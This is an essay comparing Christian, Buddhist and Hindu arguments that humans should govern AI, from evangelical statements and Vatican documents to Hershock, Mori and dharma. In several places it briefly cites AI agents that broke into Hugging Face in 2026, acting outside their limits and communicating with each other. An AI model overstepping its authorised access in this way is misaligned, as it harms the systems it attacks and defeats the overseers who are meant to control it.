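### What American Protestants have put in writing

In April 2019 about 65 evangelical leaders signed *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released it. Signatories included the Convention's president, J. D. Greear, and the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI*. The statement's twelve articles pair what the signatories affirm with what they deny.

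"Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles", which the ERLC has published in full, denies in its first article that anyone should use technology "to usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted solely to humanity. On government, it rejects machine authority more directly than most religious texts do. It says that AI, "even in a highly advanced state", should never receive the governing authority that God granted to human beings alone, and it cites Romans 13, in which Paul describes rulers as God's servants.

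The signatories do not oppose AI as such. Their second article describes it as a product of human creativity, and Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* (2019) praised them for making their theology explicit. Their third article approves of using AI "to inform and aid human reasoning". They therefore accept a machine's advice but reject its authority, a distinction that is hard to draw in practice. A judge with forty cases and a computer's risk score for each might follow the score every time, and the scores would still legally count as advice. The signatories don't explain when reliance becomes delegation. In war, they require "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI conducts or substantially enables. The "or" weakens the demand, because a review can take place after the strike.

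WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019) excerpts a Wall Street Journal article by an evangelical AI scientist who welcomed religious interest in AI but found the document disappointing. The scientist contrasted the android Data from *Star Trek* with real AI, which was "mindless and usually disembodied".

Southern Baptist messengers cited the 2019 statement when they passed their own resolution four years later. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023) acknowledges the power of AI and says the messengers want to approach it with "eschatological hope", or confidence in what God finally intends for the world. They also resolved to "proactively engage and shape" new technologies rather than react after the damage is done, as Alford (2023) reported in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial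 intelligence*. Asking people to shape a technology assumes that they have authority over it. But the messengers emphasised care and dignity more than what machines may govern. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023) quotes them as criticising ideas of humanity grounded in capabilities "rather than in divinely granted ontological status", which is the argument from status in more technical language.

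An ERLC spokesperson called the Convention the first national denomination to adopt a definitive statement on the ethics of AI, according to The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* (2023). The ERLC's later, longer guide builds on both texts and reprints them as appendices.

Other American Protestants have moved more slowly. The National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026. That month the National Council of Churches, whose 37 denominations have about 30 million members, held a breakfast roundtable on faith and AI. At the same gathering, its board approved statements on religious freedom, the death penalty, Cuba and voting. Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026) reported that members would meet again early in 2027 to decide how to provide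 guidance on new technologies.

### When the thing made becomes a god

An essay in UnHerd traces "idolatry" to the Greek *eidōlon*, meaning an insubstantial form such as a phantom, and *latreia*, meaning service, whether by a hired labourer or a worshipper. Idolatry is relevant to the question of who governs whom because someone who worships a thing also serves it.

Near its end, the Vatican document *Antiqua et nova* links ceding control to machines with idolatry. Paragraph 104 says that people are ceding control of the world's resources to machines and that some are turning to AI for meaning. Paragraph 105 calls it idolatry to put something people have made in God's place. Psalm 115 mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak. AI can speak, or gives the illusion of it, so the document suggests that it may be more seductive than the old idols. Yet human minds designed it, human writing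 trained it and human labour keeps it running. The document concludes that people who revere AI are really worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work".

Paragraph 106 quotes Wisdom 15:16–17. Wisdom is a Jewish book written in Greek, which Catholics and Orthodox Christians include in the Old Testament and most Protestants do not. Just before these verses, its author mocks a potter who shapes cooking pots and gods from the same clay. He writes that the potter is a man "whose spirit is borrowed", that a mortal can only make something dead, and that the man is better than the object he worships because he at least has life.

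The word "borrowed" expresses the same idea as stewardship. The potter's spirit is only on loan to him, so he can't put it into the clay, however splendid the statue is. The comparison between the living potter and the dead idol is less useful. It assumes that AI has no life, and even if that is right, being alive doesn't make someone the better guide on every question. A walker lost in fog can trust her compass over her own sense of direction without worshipping it.

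The departments therefore need a way to tell worship from sensible reliance. A contributor to AI and Faith suggests that idolatry is more about what people trust than what they bow to, and doubts that many have blind faith in AI, since 85% of Americans in a Pew survey were concerned or ambivalent about it. In Mint's *Does an LLM hear your prayers?*, the Catholic priest Andrew Pinsent worries about computers becoming "godlike things to which we look for truth or goodness". But people have long looked to encyclopaedias for truth, and this isn't usually called idolatry. A better test might be whether a person would let anything overrule the machine.

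By that test the evidence is mixed. Barna, a Christian research firm, surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and found that 48% of practising Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually, while 83% worry that it could misinterpret Scripture, according to Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI*. Someone who worries that AI could misinterpret the Bible is not treating it as infallible, but she may still come to depend on it, since people often rely on things they say they distrust.

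That kind of dependence is how a powerless object can come to control people. The Beatrice Institute, introducing an interview with John Wyatt of the Faraday Institute, calls it the irony of idolatry that idols with no power of their own come to have "a strange power over us". Psalm 115 continues, in the translation that *AI-dolatry* quotes, "They that make them are like unto them". *Toward a Liturgical Cosmotechnics*, in Church Life Journal, gives a plainer example. A carpenter's hammer strengthens his arm and, over the years, may tear his shoulder. He doesn't obey the hammer, but if he thinks of himself simply as its master, he overlooks some of its effects on him.

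Christianity Today's *The Silicon Calf* (2025) explains the motive for this idolatry through the story of the golden calf in Exodus 32. When Moses stayed too long on the mountain, the Israelites could not bear the uncertainty and asked his brother Aaron for a god they could see, so he made them the calf. The article compares the calf with artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Abraham makes a similar charge in the Qur'an (37:95–96), asking his people how they can worship what they carve when God created both them and what they make.

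Some Christians think this kind of criticism has made believers needlessly nervous. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* accepts highly capable AI as "a good work of our hands" and criticizes those who desperately try to prove that it doesn't really understand. Exodus gives this view some support, because the gold itself didn't make the calf an idol. The Israelites left Egypt with gold from their neighbours and used gold both for the calf and, a few chapters later, for the furnishings of God's tent.

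### Babel and Nehemiah's Jerusalem

Leo XIV also thinks that the same skills can go into good work or bad. In paragraphs 7 to 10 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he contrasts two biblical building projects. In Genesis 11, people who share one language set out to build a city and a tower reaching to the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God confuses their speech and scatters them. Leo sees in Babel the temptation to build a future that "excludes God and reduces the other to a means" (quoted in Mint's *AI has a god problem*).

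His alternative is Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court who went to Jerusalem in the fifth century BC to rebuild its ruined walls. The Order of the Holy Sepulchre's *Scegliamo la via di Neemia* ("Let us choose Nehemiah's way") quotes a message in which Leo applies the story to AI. He imagines a building site "in which technical progress learns to serve human life", and tells readers not to fear AI but to keep asking what it means for human beings.

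Nehemiah suits an argument about lent authority because he asked the king for leave to go and carried letters authorising the work. He inspected the damage before announcing a plan, and many families repaired the stretch of wall nearest their own homes, so everyone could see who was building and for whom. When he learned that rich lenders were taking poor people's fields and children as security, he made them stop. But he also told the neighbouring peoples that they had no share in Jerusalem, which makes him an awkward model for technology that is supposed to benefit all humanity.

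The story of Babel is a warning about proud builders, and the story of Nehemiah is a lesson in building well. Nobody in either story takes orders from the tower or the wall. A wall also stays where people put it, while an AI agent keeps acting when its makers are no longer present. The contrast between the two stories is therefore more useful to companies designing an AI system than to officials deciding whether to obey one.

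Cameron Berg, who runs a group that studies AI consciousness, uses the story of Babel against the Pope. In a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Will the Pope Apologize to AI?* (2026), he describes the tower's builders as too absorbed in their ambition to ask what they were building. If AI systems could have moral status, the Church, like the AI companies, might have failed to ask the same question.

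### Antichrist, rebellion and worship

Some American preachers expect the builders to succeed. Joseph Hutchinson, 74, the pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, began a sermon with the Book of Revelation, the New Testament's prophecy of the end of the world, and told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". He said that in roughly fifty years of preaching he had heard more anxiety about AI than about anything else, including war and the economy. Tim Higgins of the Wall Street Journal interviewed him for an October 2026 report, which Mint republished.

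Preachers with far larger audiences make similar connections. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zeka 'kıyamet' senaryolarına dahil edildi*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes Philip Anthony Mitchell of Atlanta, the megachurch pastor Greg Laurie and the podcaster Mike Signorelli. All three accept that AI can do good, but warn that the Antichrist, a deceiver who rules before Christ defeats him, could use it to trick people into worshipping him instead of God. In Revelation 13, a second beast has people make an image of the first, gives the image breath so that it can speak, and has those who refuse to worship it killed. Chatbots remind some readers of this image because they too can talk.

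James McGrath, a New Testament scholar at Butler University who writes as religionprof, says in *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026) that his big concern is that people will treat the work of their hands as divine, not that AI "will become sentient and rebel." He doesn't dismiss the technology, and in The Daily Beast's *The New Religions Obsessed With AI* he found it interesting that an AI might transcend the people who made it.

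McGrath and Hutchinson both warn of false worship, and neither makes the software the villain. McGrath blames only its users, and the preachers' prophecy blames the Antichrist, although Hutchinson's phrase gives the machine an ambition. They differ more over what people can do about the danger. The danger McGrath describes would recede if people changed how they treated AI. Hutchinson thinks the future is already foretold, and told Higgins that it "doesn't scare me", though it bothers him for people who aren't ready. A preacher can believe that AI will help bring on the end times without wanting to restrain it. Hutchinson hopes AI will find cures, and he agrees with President Trump that America shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead.

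Revelation is also poor evidence about any particular machine. Many Christians read it as about Roman persecution of the early Church, and Americans have matched its villains to people in the news before. Jeffrey Pugh, a professor at Elon University, recalls in Cumhuriyet's report that his grandmother thought Franklin Roosevelt was the Antichrist. Herzfeld says in the same report that such talk flourishes in times of great change because it lets people feel that events are part of God's plan. About 40% of American adults told Pew in 2022 that they believed they were living in the end times.

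McGrath ties rebellion too closely to sentience. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted outside their limits, whether or not they felt or wanted anything. Worship and loss of control can also reinforce each other, since people who revere a system will be slow to switch it off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to agree. He wrote that he was uncomfortable with people giving AI models "religious force or a surrender of human judgment", and called this a real safety issue.

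### A church for an artificial godhead

Way of the Future, a church that Anthony Levandowski founded in 2015, is already an example of what McGrath fears. Levandowski was an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google. The church's filing, which the University of Chicago Divinity School quotes, gave its purpose as promoting "the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and improving society through worship of it. The school's commentary points out that "realization" is ambiguous. The founders might have meant to build a god, or to discover one that already existed. Only the first would be exactly the idolatry that Wisdom describes.

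Levandowski closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. He announced a revival in November 2023, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. By his own count, "a couple thousand people" were joining him, which is a small following. He spoke of things that can see and know everything and "maybe help us and guide us" in the way people would expect God to.

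He told Wired in 2017 that humans run the planet because they are smarter than other animals, that something much smarter would eventually take charge, and that he wanted the handover to be peaceful. This is the argument from ability taken to its conclusion. A believer in stewardship would dispute his first claim and say that people run the planet because God appointed them. Someone who doesn't believe in God has to answer him differently, perhaps by asking whether the machine would care about the people in its charge.

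Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* warns against dismissing Levandowski's church as Silicon Valley excess, because AI research has long drawn on religious hopes of escaping the body and death. Those hopes reappear among people who welcome a successor to humanity. Atheists can also object to the church. The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* argues that there is no need for a "Godhead" whose will reaches everyone else through "a well-paid human expert". In practice, people who obeyed such a god would be obeying whoever ran its servers.

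### Children, laws and other things people make

Making something doesn't in general give the maker a right to rule it, though the argument often sounds as if it does. Parents bring children into the world, but their authority shrinks as the children grow, and few people think it wrong for a woman of forty to become her father's boss or his prime minister.

Defenders of stewardship can reasonably reply that parents do not design a child as a carpenter designs a chair, and that Christians have long distinguished begetting from making. More importantly, God entrusts the child with the same stewardship as her parents, who look after her until she can exercise it herself. That stewardship gives people authority over tools, but parents have no such authority over a grown daughter because she shares it. Basing authority on stewardship rather than on making also explains why people can have authority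 over horses, which they did not make.

If this reply is right and making is not what matters, the slogan that people must not obey the work of their hands proves nothing by itself. The defender must also show that a machine cannot receive the trust. Most would say that it can't answer to God, or that God has never offered it the role. If machines turned out to have moral status, the fact that people made them would be an even weaker reason for commanding them.

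Laws are a harder case than children. People write constitutions and found courts, then obey them, often against their own wishes, so people are already ruled by things they made, and most churches approve. A defender of stewardship could reply that people keep authority over the law because human judges apply it and human legislators can repeal it. In Mark 2:27 Jesus says that the sabbath was made for man, not man for the sabbath, and a legislator might say the same of laws. But this reply would also permit an AI system that people had set up by law, could overrule case by case and could abolish. Stewardship excludes government by a machine that nobody can correct, but it is less clear that it excludes every machine that makes decisions about people.

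Some believers would rather base human authority over AI on the fact that people made it, because biblical writers often trace God's authority to his having made the world. Scalia stresses that God creates from nothing and understands what he has made, while human inventors do not fully understand themselves, other people or their inventions. This difference protects God's authority from comparison with an engineer's, but it also weakens the engineer's claim to be in charge. An engineer who doesn't fully understand his machine has a stronger duty to make sure it can be stopped, but less reason to expect that he can do so.

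### Lynn White's complaint

The historian Lynn White blamed the dominion teaching for environmental harm. His 1967 paper in *Science*, *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis*, argued that Western Christianity was the most human-centred religion the world had seen. Christianity, he said, had taught people that God made nature for their benefit, and by driving out the belief that springs and trees had spirits, it let them exploit nature without caring about its feelings. If he was right, religious leaders who ask for human control of AI may be encouraging the same attitude that harmed nature.

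The usual reply is that White described an abuse of Genesis. Pope Francis gave this reply in paragraph 67 of *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. He admitted that Christians had sometimes misread their Scriptures, but denied that being made in God's image justifies absolute domination over other creatures. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* applies the reply to technology in paragraph 97. It rejects the "distorted anthropocentrism" of the technocratic paradigm, Francis's name for letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. It says that created things have value beyond their usefulness, and that people answer to God for how they treat them.

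This works as a defence of the doctrine, but it is a weaker answer to White, who was writing about what Christians had done with Genesis. For centuries few people followed the correct reading, so it could not have protected many forests. Historians have also objected that societies without Genesis cut down their forests too, so the teaching can't be the whole cause.

Stewardship would require human control of AI to include care for the environment. Paragraph 96 of *Antiqua et Nova* criticises large models' consumption of energy and water and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions. A company could keep every system obedient and able to be shut down while its data centres drained a river that farmers depend on. Someone who cared only about who was in charge would not object, but a steward would, because in Genesis 2:15 the man is put in the garden to keep it as well as to work it.

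## Buddhist and Hindu arguments for human guidance of AI

Some Buddhists and Hindus want people to guide AI, and their case depends more on human intentions and wisdom than on what human beings are. Buddhists don't believe in a creator, so they can't argue that God made people in his image or left the world in their care. Most Hindus do believe in God, or in many gods, but they commonly see the divine in all living things, not only in humans.

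Scholars have made most of the developed Buddhist and Hindu arguments for human guidance of AI. Religious authorities have contributed little, and no Buddhist or Hindu body appears to have issued anything as detailed as *Magnifica Humanitas*.

### The Dalai Lama on machines and minds

In September 2018 the Dalai Lama, the best-known leader of Tibetan Buddhism, joined a public discussion of robotics in an Amsterdam church. Tilly Lockey, a British girl who had lost her hands to meningitis as a baby and was working with engineers on bionic ones, asked him how technology and compassion could help people. According to the Office of His Holiness the Dalai Lama's *Compassion & Technology and the Life of the Buddha* (2018), he replied, "Machines are very important, but they are controlled by human beings," and added that people act constructively when positive emotions motivate them.

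The first remark only describes machines. If a machine escaped control, the remark would be false, and a listener still wouldn't know what to do. The second is closer to an argument. Buddhists use *karma* for intentional action and its results, and the Buddha identified it with intention itself. A woman who steps on a beetle she hasn't seen has not done the wrong of killing, but a man who sends a drone to kill someone has, even though he never touches the victim. If people's intentions direct machines, the way to make machines do good is to improve those intentions. The Dalai Lama reasoned like this about surveillance when he met reporters the same day. He disapproved of its oppressive uses but blamed the motives of the people responsible, not the technology.

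This reasoning works only when machines do what someone intends. Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to break into Hugging Face, and they probably would have done so even if the engineers had had kinder motives.

The Dalai Lama also met a robot that a sick pupil used to attend her classes from home, and asked whether it could read his mind. He said he didn't believe such technology could reproduce the human mind, but added, "you may yet prove me wrong." Leo XIV, by contrast, flatly denies that AI systems have experiences. The Dalai Lama's doubt comes from a Tibetan account in which consciousness has several levels. Waking consciousness is coarse and depends on the brain and the senses, while the subtlest level appears at death. He said that his tutor's body had stayed fresh for thirteen days after clinical death because this subtle consciousness remained.

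On that account, an engineer who copied everything the brain does would reproduce only the coarse level. But Tibetan Buddhists also believe that a stream of consciousness can leave one body and continue in another, and it isn't obvious why the next body would have to be made of flesh.

In October 2025 more than 120 scientists, monks, nuns and others met below the Dalai Lama's residence in Dharamsala, India, to discuss minds and AI. The Office of His Holiness the Dalai Lama's *Mind & Life Dialogue XXXIX* (2025) contains the sentence "We should not forget the primacy of human beings in all of this." The sentence comes from a summary of the sessions, not from the Dalai Lama. His quoted remarks to the participants the next day don't mention AI. The clearest claim from a monk came from Geshé Lodoe Sangpo of Gaden Jangtsé Monastery, who said that AI cannot love but can help people love better.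 The report gives no argument for the claim that AI cannot love.

### Hershock's objection to obedient machines

The philosopher Peter Hershock has made the fullest Buddhist argument about AI. He is a scholar, not a religious authority, although he helped found Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI, according to American University's *Peter D. Hershock, East-West Center*. In *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (Richard and Hershock, 2022), a conversation about his book *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he says that the greatest threat is AI that amplifies the conflicts among human values, rather than AI that departs from those values.

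Suppose a landlord and a tenant are in a dispute, and each has an AI agent that does exactly what they want. Both agents are aligned, but the dispute gets worse because each side can now draft a hundred hostile letters a day. Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, calls this an "alignment predicament" to distinguish it from the technical problem of alignment. Engineers can solve a problem when people agree on what would count as a solution, but in a predicament people disagree about that because their values conflict, so they have to change what they value.

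Hershock thinks AI is making such change harder. Companies that profit from attention train systems to learn what holds it and supply more of the same. Someone who can't direct her attention can't freely form intentions, and without free intentions, he writes, "the line between choice and compulsion dissolves." Since Buddhists hold that intentions shape a person's life, he regards this as damage to what practice is supposed to train.

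The idea of subordination doesn't cover the kind of influence Hershock describes. A video app is subordinate in all three senses: it gives its user what she wants, has no authority over her, and disappears when she deletes it. Hershock would still say that it was shaping the person who is meant to be in charge. In the conversation with Richard, he warns of an "ethical singularity", a point after which people can no longer correct their own course. In 2022 he thought it might arrive within ten to twenty years, well before superintelligence.

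He also rejects the term "human-centred" and prefers "humane". Human beings have committed genocide in the name of their values and built enough nuclear weapons to make the earth uninhabitable, so AI that embodies those values is to him "a profoundly frightening prospect". He therefore does not treat human primacy as good in itself. Richard and Hershock list six qualities for people to cultivate, including generosity, patience and wisdom, but Hershock says that what comes next "will have to be improvised", which offers little help to a regulator who must approve or refuse a system this month.

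He may also have set misalignment aside too quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not give anyone more of what they wanted. A society could face both dangers at once, and people whose attention is for sale would find it hard to notice that a system was out of control.

### Mori's robots and a preaching Kannon

In *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974, English translation 1981), the Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori argued that robots have Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening that many East Asian Buddhists attribute to all beings and some even to plants and stones. He denied that humans and machines are master and slave. In his view, people gain dignity by recognising that machines share their nature, and those who recognise this will design good machines and use them for good purposes.

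Mori therefore keeps human guidance, with people designing and operating the robots, but he doesn't rank people above them. But if a stone has Buddha-nature, then a robot's having it doesn't show that the robot can feel, choose or give advice worth following.

In 2019 Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, introduced Mindar, a robot that gives a sermon on the Heart Sutra, a short, widely recited Buddhist text. Mindar has a silicone face and exposed metal parts, and it represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion (a bodhisattva seeks awakening for the sake of all beings). According to the Lotus Sutra, Kannon takes whatever form will help those who need teaching, so the temple could present a robot as one more form. The project's purpose was to create an image that speaks, unlike the mute idols of Psalm 115.

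Mindar is weak evidence that Buddhists accept the authority of AI. When the temple introduced the robot, it delivered a sermon that people had written and couldn't answer questions from the audience, so it was more like a statue with a recording than a chatbot. Mindar does show that one temple saw nothing improper in letting a machine represent a sacred figure.

### Care as the measure of a mind

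In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) try to explain what would make a machine matter morally. The team includes a Buddhist-studies scholar in Kathmandu and the American biologist Michael Levin. They define stress as the gap between a being's present state and its best one, and use the word to translate *duḥkha*, usually rendered as "suffering". They define care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and pursue that relief.

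They compare minds by the largest goals each can pursue. A bacterium's largest goal is to manage the sugar around it. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, while people work for things they won't live to see. Someone who takes the bodhisattva's vow extends her concern without limit, to every sentient being, although her abilities stay the same. The team recommends the vow as a design principle for AI.

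Doctor and colleagues begin their argument about moral duty with a wife whose kidney is replaced by an engineered one. Nobody thinks that this changes what her husband owes her. Surgeons then replace more organs, part of her brain, and finally all of it, preserving every function. Doctor and colleagues conclude that neither what she is made of nor how she came to be can settle what he owes her. They propose to base it on how much care a being can show for others, now or potentially. Their conclusion rules out tests of origin such as the one Ashkenazi applies to the golem.

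Their definition of stress is too broad. It covers a thermostat in a cold room, which has a gap between its present state and its target, but people don't think a thermostat suffers. They also equate stress with negative reward, the score that steers some AI systems away from an action during training, but a low score may not hurt anyone. The care test seems too narrow. A snake may care for no other creature and still feel pain, and Buddhists traditionally extend compassion to it.

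The paper's optimism that intelligence brings kindness is also doubtful. The team argues that a being who vowed to subjugate everyone for its own pleasure would have a narrower mind than a bodhisattva, because personal desires are limited. But a tyrant would have to understand everyone in order to control them. If the team is wrong, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to be kind. Even if the team is right, a machine might one day care more widely than any person does, and on the team's view people would then have no special claim to guide it.

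### Where the Buddhist argument leaves the Abrahamic one

None of these writers sets out a complete argument for human guidance, but one can be assembled from Buddhist premises:

1. Every being that can suffer deserves compassion.
2. The moral weight of an act lies in the intention behind it and in its effect on suffering.
3. Present machines neither suffer nor form intentions of their own.
4. The intentions that machines carry out are therefore people's.
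5. People should guide machines so as to reduce suffering, and train their own minds so that they guide them well.

The Buddhist argument begins with suffering and so includes animals, while the Christian argument begins with the belief that God made only human beings in his image. *Un patto tra le fedi per algoritmi "umani"* (2026), an opinion piece in the Italian Catholic newspaper Avvenire, includes Buddhists among those who hold that human dignity doesn't depend only on technical progress or productivity. Many Buddhists would agree, but that doesn't commit them to giving humans a separate moral status from other animals.

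Buddhists prize human birth because it offers an unusually good chance of awakening. Animals understand too little to pursue awakening, and the gods are too comfortable to seek it. In an early text, the Buddha compares the rarity of human birth to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, will put its head through a ring floating on the ocean. People can waste this rare opportunity, unlike the image of God, which the Vatican departments say no one can lose by living badly.

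Buddhism still ranks beings in some ways. Under the traditional monastic code, a monk who deliberately kills a human being is expelled for life, while one who deliberately kills an animal must confess it. A machine that could suffer but couldn't seek awakening might rank closer to an animal than to a human. If Mori is right that robots can awaken, this reason for ranking them below humans would no longer apply.

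New evidence could overturn only one premise of these arguments, that machines neither suffer nor form intentions. If a machine turned out to feel pain, a Christian could still believe that only humans bear God's image, but a Buddhist would have to count the machine among the beings whose suffering people should try to end. A machine that formed intentions would also have its own karma, and guiding it would be more like raising a child than steering a car.

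### Dharma and the need for wisdom

Hindu writers on AI usually begin with power. *Dharma* means right order and the duties that uphold it, and power that ignores it is dangerous even to its owner. In a popular story, the demon Bhasmasura persuades the god Shiva to let him turn anyone to ash by touching their head, and immediately tries it on Shiva. Shiva has to run because he can't take the gift back, which engineers would call a failure of correctability. The god Vishnu saves him by appearing as a beautiful dancer and tricking the demon into touching his own head.

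*Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 opinion piece on the Indian news site ABP Live, welcomes Leo's encyclical and asks India to bring religions together in a lasting alliance on AI. It argues that technology exists "to serve humanity, never the other way around", and bases this on the Gayatri Mantra, an ancient verse that Hindus recite to ask that their intellect be inspired and guided. It says that people who are building powerful machines need greater wisdom more than they need cleverer devices.

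The article draws on the teaching of Shriram Sharma Acharya, who founded the Hindu spiritual movement All World Gayatri Pariwar, but it is a newspaper opinion piece, not an official declaration by the movement. The movement makes a milder request on its own website, where its account of a conference before India's 2026 AI summit speaks of balancing technical progress with "strong ethical and spiritual guardrails". Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalaya, the university where the movement held the conference, says that without ethics and spirituality AI's "power may remain incomplete", which seems to describe a shortcoming more than a danger. At the summit, the university's pro-vice chancellor, Chinmay Pandya, also asked for regulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *India's AI Potential Hinges on Ethical Guidelines, Says Dr. Pandya* (2026).

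Some talk of dharma comes from the government. In a speech on the website of IIPA, a public administration institute, the head of the government's India AI Mission, who has a programme to promote, called AI "a manifestation of the eternal principle of Dharma" and said that wisdom and ethics must guide it. If AI already manifests dharma, it is less clear why it needs guidance.

The appeal to wisdom has the same weakness as the appeal to human ability, since a machine might one day be wiser than people. A Hindu could answer that wisdom comes from self-discipline and self-knowledge, which no amount of information can replace. The Bhagavad Gita suggests another answer when Krishna teaches that it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well. On that principle, a judge who handed her cases to a machine would fail in her duty even if the machine were more accurate. But Hindus have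 also used this verse to keep people in their caste's occupations, and many now reject that use.

### Many Hindu views, and a chatbot that speaks for Krishna

Hindus also disagree about what a machine ultimately is. Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* that Hinduism is a group of traditions with no single doctrine. Advaita, the non-dualist school, teaches that only one reality ultimately exists, so a person and a laptop cannot be ultimately different. Dvaita, the dualist school, treats God, souls and matter as truly distinct. A follower of Dvaita could argue, much as many Christians do, that a machine is only matter.

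The biblical attack on idols is even harder to apply to Hinduism. Many Hindus worship images made by craftsmen, after a rite that invites the deity to be present in them, so they can't consistently argue that people must never bow to the work of human hands. They can still object to a machine that claims a god's authority without such a rite, or that attributes invented words to a god.

Das and colleagues interviewed 15 Bangladeshi Hindus, aged 25 to 63, about chatbots and AI-generated religious images. A 52-year-old woman with little knowledge of scripture had asked AI for verses to help her with stress at the office, and described it as a kind of bridge to the teachings. Others also found AI useful, but the researchers heard concerns about systems that simulate a divine presence or reduce many traditions to one answer. They recruited partly through their own networks, so the interviews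 can't show how common these opinions are. They recommend that religious chatbots admit their limits, preserve differences between traditions and avoid simulating sacred authority. A chatbot that followed these recommendations could still suggest verses, but would not claim to be a deity such as Krishna.

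## Moral responsibility that cannot be handed to a machine

The stewardship argument also assumed that a machine can't answer for what it does. The same premise supports a separate argument, which people of any religion or none can follow. Some decisions about a person, such as whether to jail him or kill him, are so grave that they should come from someone with a conscience, who can give reasons and accept blame if the decision was wrong. A machine can't do that, so if people hand it the decision, nobody will be responsible.

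The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because anyone can still ask the official why he handed over the decision. Paragraph 111 of the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who wrote that "it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". The official may escape responsibility only if it can be transferred. Otherwise he keeps it whatever he does, and there is no gap in responsibility to worry about.

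Paragraph 44 suggests how the departments would answer. They say that only persons can be fully responsible, but that it's hard to tell which person is when a learning system produces a bad result by steps nobody can follow. They therefore want people to be accountable at each stage of a decision. On this view someone is usually still responsible, but an injured person's family may never find out who. This claim is more modest than the claim that nobody is responsible, and easier to defend.

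Answering for a decision also takes more than explaining it. A chatbot that refuses someone a loan will give reasons if she asks and apologise if she objects, but it has nothing to lose by apologising. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a related objection to military robots, that if one caused terrible harm there would be no one to punish. The departments trace the problem to machines' lack of conscience. But even a machine with feelings might be unable to answer for a death if nobody knew what would count as punishing it.

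### Francis on choosing and deciding

Pope Francis gave the best-known version of the argument in a speech to G7 leaders in southern Italy on 14 June 2024. In the published text, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Holy See Press Office, 2024), he says that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. He says that humans choose too, but can also decide "in their hearts". A decision requires practical evaluation, which he connects with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom.

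A satnav that picks the quickest of three routes is making a choice in this sense. A woman faces a decision when her dying father has told her not to come and she has to work out whether he meant it, because nobody has given her a criterion and she will have to live with the result.

The distinction is open to challenge as a description of mental processes, because a current AI model can list the considerations on both sides of the daughter's problem and recommend something sensible. The distinction is stronger as a claim about commitment. When the daughter decides, she takes responsibility for the outcome, and her brother can reproach her for it years later.

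Francis's main example is a program that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve his sentence at home. The program predicts whether he will reoffend, using information such as his offence and his behaviour in prison. It may also have access to his ethnic origin, education and credit rating. An unpaid parking fine from years ago could count against him. Francis worries that judges who use such programs may in practice give the machine "the last word" on someone's future.

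He objects that the categories may contain prejudice, and that a machine can't take into account people's ability to surprise us. Better data might reduce the prejudice. The point about surprise is less clear, since a score that gives a prisoner a 30% chance of reoffending already allows for both outcomes, and judges make predictions too. But a judge can also take a chance on a prisoner, knowing the odds, and answer for it if he reoffends. The Vatican departments seem to have this in mind in paragraph 94 of their note, which quotes Francis's warning against letting algorithms exclude mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people can change.

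Francis was blunter about weapons: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He also used "choose" for what machines already do, so the rule covers even a purely technical selection. He wanted states to increase human control over lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without human intervention, and ultimately to ban their use. According to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024), he was repeating an earlier demand.

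Francis also admitted that neither users nor programmers would fully control whether advanced AI was used well. One reason he gave was that AI programs would probably soon communicate directly with each other, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did two years later. If he was right, the "proper human control" he asked for will always be incomplete, and governments have to decide how much control is enough for each kind of decision.

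### Leo XIV on loans, jobs and weapons

Leo XIV applies the argument to credit, jobs and public services in paragraphs 102 to 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. At the encyclical's launch, he said he had heard "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons and about algorithms that can deny people healthcare, employment or security because of unjust data, according to Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*.

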